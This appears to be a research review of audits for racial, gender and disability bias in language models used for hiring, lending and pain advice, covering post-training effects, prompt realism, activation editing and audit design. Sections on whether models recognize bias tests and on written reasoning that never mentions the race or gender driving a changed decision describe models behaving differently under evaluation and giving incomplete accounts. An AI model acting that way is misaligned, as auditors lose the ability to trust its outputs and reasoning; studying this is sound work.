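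Post-training also made the models agree more often on whom to reject. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, but age also had an effect. After post-training, the share was 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones.

These figures show a risk that audits of single models miss. If many employers use similar models, an applicant whom one model undervalues may be undervalued elsewhere too. The figures do not mean that 17.3% of people would fail to find work, because every model compared the same applicant with the same rival for the same job, whereas a real applicant faces different rivals at different companies.

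### When the model does not register race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer the most direct evidence that alignment training can hide bias. They tested Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. To measure explicit bias, they asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" or "white" to words such as "grenade". To measure implicit bias, they gave it two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to write "black" beside one and "white" beside the other. Other pairs contrasted guilt with innocence, or unpleasant words with pleasant ones.

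Alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%. But the share of implicit answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score 50%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the color words, the aligned model gave the Black name the negative word 38.5% of the time, so it leaned slightly against the white names.

Sun and colleagues argue that the model's safeguards act only when it represents a prompt as being about race. A name makes this clear, but "black" and "white" can be read as just colors. To test this, they copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's internal activity for the two words into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or color. The aligned model leaned toward color, while the base model gave the two meanings about equal weight.

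They then made the aligned 8B model treat the words as racial. Replacing its internal activity with activity from a prompt about race cut implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples in which the words referred to race cut it to 42.4%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed how the model interpreted the words and its answers changed too.

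These results do not prove that alignment made the model more racist, because some of the increase after alignment may reflect a change in which meaning of the words the model chose. A model that reads "black" as a color may pair it with "awful" because English often links darkness with bad things. When the prompt told the 70B model to treat the words purely as colors, it scored 93.6%, almost the same as before. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever produced it.

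The smaller model, Llama 3 8B, also fits the account only partly. Even after alignment, it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its safeguards were weak when the question was direct. All these tests measure word associations, which may not predict decisions about people.

If the account is right, a name like Lakisha Washington signals race clearly enough to trigger the safeguards, so a name-based audit could miss bias triggered by vaguer cues. Dialect may be one such cue. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models recommended speakers of African American English for less prestigious jobs. A direct test would give a model the same hiring decision several times, each time with a vaguer signal of race.

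### Advice about pain

Medical advice is a limited test of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) examined whether a name would reveal bias that models avoid when the prompt states a patient's race. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients receive less pain treatment than white patients, and models could have learned this pattern from medical text.

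In November 2026, researchers tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some with different settings, for a total of 24 configurations. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend opioids. The main set of 50 cases came from Q-Pain, an earlier test written with a clinician. The researchers used ten names for each combination of race and sex.

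None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction within each configuration, and all six favored Black patients and came from prompts that stated race. There was no sign of bias against Black or Hispanic patients when names indicated race, which is evidence against the idea that stating race had masked such bias. But a name is still a fairly clear cue, so the result does not rule out bias triggered by subtler ones.

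The evidence of equal treatment is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. In the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. For the decision to offer an opioid, they could only rule out differences larger than about 16 percentage points, so there could still be a gap that would matter to patients.

Earlier research with Q-Pain found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had no alignment training. This contrast would be expected if alignment had removed the bias, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also much older and less capable. Young and Matthews did not compare base models with their aligned versions.

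They ran several models with reasoning both on and off, which Gao and colleagues had not done. Reasoning changed the models' overall ratings and prescriptions more than it changed the differences between patients. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patients in the Q-Pain cases, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose 6% of the time and another 93%.

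## Can an audit that finds no bias be trusted?

Several audits of recent models, including those of GPT-5.4-mini in hiring and of 17 models in pain treatment, have found little or no difference between groups. The models may treat the groups alike. But an audit can also miss a bias if its prompts omit whatever brings it out, if the model responds differently to an obvious test, or if an average hides the differences.

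### Adding realistic detail

Most audits give a model a résumé and a short instruction, while a real employer might also describe the company and say how selective it is. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether such details matter. The study varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, one of which warned of legal consequences and prohibited discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups.

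With these simple prompts, the gaps were about 2 percentage points or smaller. The researchers then added the company's name, the job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and favored Black candidates and women. Gao and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in most models from 2024 onward.

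The gaps were hard to predict. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt restricted selection to candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting that language made little difference.

The gap grew partly because Mistral Small was more selective in the realistic setting, where it accepted 40% of candidates, compared with 87% in the simple one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cut-off for a name to change the decision. If the model's underlying scores follow a bell curve, a preference that produces a 2-point gap at an 87% acceptance rate would produce a gap of about 4 points at 40%. The added details seem to have strengthened the preference itself, which would account for the remaining 7 points.

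Karvonen and Marks also searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or gender. They found none, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. In one pair, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and described the skills from her 20 years of mostly military experience as transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly citing a lack of experience at a modern technology company.

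Written reasoning is sometimes more informative than this. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) reused résumés from this study to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They looked for biases that the reasoning cited in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. The racial and gender gaps that met this standard were about 3 to 5 points, and all favored Black candidates or women. In many other cases, the researchers excluded race or gender because the reasoning cited it too often. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore catch some biases, but the absence of any mention of a bias is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

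In a further test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead listed each candidate as a member of a college's alumni network. The open models favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, so hiding names would not have prevented this bias.

### Editing race and gender out of a model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside four open models. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space that these numbers define. The researchers looked for a race direction and a gender direction at each layer, and edited the activations along them:

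1. They gave the model short artificial scenarios, written for Tamkin and colleagues' earlier study, and averaged the activations separately for each group, such as people with Black and white names.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by how much it normally varies. Rescaling the result to length 1 gave the direction, *u*.
3. They measured how far each group's average lay along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.
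4. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation *v* with *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*, where *v·u* is how far *v* lies along the direction.

Suppose activations for Black names average 4 along the race direction and those for white names average 2. An activation at 3.8 or 2.1 moves to the midpoint, 3, while everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the two groups apart.

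After the edit, gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the preference for candidates from Howard and Morehouse, even though the researchers had derived the directions from other material. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college and were not just responding to its prestige.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this increase is larger than any racial gap they reported for the open models in that setting, so the edit probably changed other judgments too. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which outside auditors of GPT or Claude do not have.

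### Rating one applicant or ranking several

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that the form of the question may explain why earlier audits disagreed about the direction of bias. Lukk asked 14 models to judge requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white ones, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants an average of 0.067 positions below white ones, or one place in every 15 rankings. The reversal was clear only for Asian claimants, because the penalty for Hispanic claimants was not statistically significant and Black claimants had none.

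In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models: two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering three racial groups and gender in each domain and format. None was significant after correction for multiple testing.

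How much this rules out depends on whether the audit used ratings or rankings. For ratings, the researchers could exclude an advantage for Black applicants as large as Lukk's 0.09 points in all three domains. For rankings, they could exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions only in hiring, after adding 600 sets of applicants to the original 150. The test could not reliably detect ranking penalties smaller than about 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage. The hiring result also compares Black and white applicants, but the penalty in Lukk's data fell on Asian claimants.

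The models rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher in both hiring and lending. Either difference would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested, so a small advantage may exist.

The yes-or-no hiring decisions gave the most precise result. The callback gap was 0.2 points, and the data were inconsistent with a gap much above half a point, let alone the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues found among employers. But the study used only 12 basic applications in each domain. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when an application is close to the cut-off, and 12 applications may include few such cases.

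To test whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, and the effects in dispute are about that small.

A bigger change of task can reverse the direction of bias. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models. The models mostly favored women when they had to choose between equal candidates, but followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely about people in different jobs. Two widely used tests with direct questions about stereotypes detected almost no bias, because the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The other eight tests all detected bias, but their rankings of the models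 from most to least biased matched no better than chance. An employer therefore can't use a single test's score to pick the least biased model.

### Effects of the test itself

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places. In standardized units, this effect was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two was not significant. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste, but the order of two résumés affected which one the models chose. An auditor who always lists the same group first could mistake this order effect for discrimination.

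Vohra and Ravikiran found another such error in their own work. When they reworded the rating instruction, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. But the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones paired with white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

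### Do models recognize the test?

A model might treat people equally only when it detects that a prompt is a bias test, and Lukk found a pattern consistent with this. When models divided $10,000 among people whose requests differed only in the name, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When Lukk disguised the comparison by giving each person different circumstances, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the sets that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

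The larger gap is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it appears. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences raise the average instead of canceling out. Requests about different needs are likely to produce more of these random differences.

The models may also have split the money equally simply because identical requests deserve identical amounts. Lukk points out that models rarely split it equally when the requests differed only in the cause of the problem, for example when one person was laid off and the other was fired for drinking. But a model may treat the cause as a reason to give one person more, so a better comparison would vary a detail that has no bearing on how much each person should get.

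Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of an application that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The models declared a tie every time, just as they did when the copies differed by race. A tie therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding a racial preference. The instructions allowed ties, and the applications were equally good.

The researchers also showed models their earlier prompts and asked what each one was for. The models identified every obvious racial comparison as a fairness test when given a list of possible purposes, and 89% of them when answering in their own words. But they also described 89% of the hobby and neighborhood comparisons as bias tests, so the study cannot separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of seeing identical applications.

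When researchers asked about disguised comparisons, models picked "fairness test" from a list 70% of the time but volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. They also picked it for 74% of comparisons with no racial difference, which suggests that the list prompted the answer. The ranking results came from disguised comparisons, so test recognition is unlikely to explain why they showed no bias.

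Other research shows that signs of a test can change a model's answers. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a bias unrelated to demographic groups. When not told this, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that six open models used "he" less and "they" more when prompts mentioned gender or gave test-like instructions. They argue that a model need not be aware of being tested for this to happen. It may have learned from its training text that neutral wording usually follows such prompts. Either way, its answers in the test may differ from those it gives in ordinary use.

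### Differences that an average misses

Employers may also ask a chatbot to summarize résumés for someone else to judge. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected 982,656 summaries from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. They built résumés from standard US descriptions of job tasks and submitted each one under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

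The facts and the average tone stayed largely the same across names. The assessments varied more, mainly in a small number of extreme cases. Llama's output about the same chief executive candidate included "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" under a Black man's, which sounds more like a description of someone who has already done the job.

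To separate such differences from random variation, the researchers ran each prompt twice under the same name. They called a difference in wording extreme if it exceeded 95% of the differences between these same-name runs. In the three open models, changing the name produced extreme differences more often than rerunning the prompt did. In GPT-4o-mini, the rate of extreme differences was close to that expected from random variation.

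GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then acted as recruiters and scored each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. For summaries written by Gemma, the table shows how often an applicant's scores differed by at least two points across the eight names.

| What the recruiter model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

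When the recruiter models read only the assessment, the groups' average scores barely differed because gains and losses for individual applicants canceled out. An ordinary audit would therefore have found no problem. But the extra instability in individual scores almost disappeared when the models read the full summary, as an employer would normally have them do.

Much of the instability also had little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of cases where changing the name produced an extreme difference in wording, rerunning the prompt with the same name also produced one. Names mostly amplified judgments that were already unstable. This instability is unfair to an applicant who loses an interview by chance, but it is not evidence that the models disadvantage a particular group.

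### What a sound audit needs

The large gaps that Karvonen and Marks found do not directly contradict Vohra and Ravikiran's null result. Both teams found little racial bias with short prompts. Only Karvonen and Marks added company descriptions or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, and they tested older models. Developers may have removed the bias since then, or the same details might bring it out in newer models too. Running the realistic prompts on the 2026 models would show which is the case.

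Some 2026 models still score candidates differently depending on their names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, found that five models scored candidates with women's names higher than identically qualified candidates with men's names. The difference was significant in four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. A null result for one set of models and prompts therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that chatbots in general are unbiased.

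Vohra and Ravikiran recommend that auditors use several question formats, plant a known disparity to show what the test can detect, and check that every group receives equally strong applications. Karvonen and Marks's findings show that audits also need realistic context, including the employer's actual instructions and selectivity. Auditors should also report refusals separately. In tests by Guey and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every forced choice between a man and a woman, and counting those refusals as unbiased decisions would give a model a better score for not answering.

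Auditors should also test cues other than names. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models respond to how old or popular a name seems, and Gaebler and colleagues found that other details can reveal a person's group even without a name. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had models write German résumés from identical profiles under men's and women's names. After the researchers deleted the names and neutralized gendered job titles, a simple statistical model could still reliably tell which résumés the models had written for women. Sun and colleagues' results with ambiguous words are another reason to test subtler cues.

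A name-based audit would miss bias against groups that have no characteristic names, such as disabled people. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models across 177 occupations and stated applicants' characteristics outright. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models that the researchers tested before and after post-training, the penalty for disability more than doubled.
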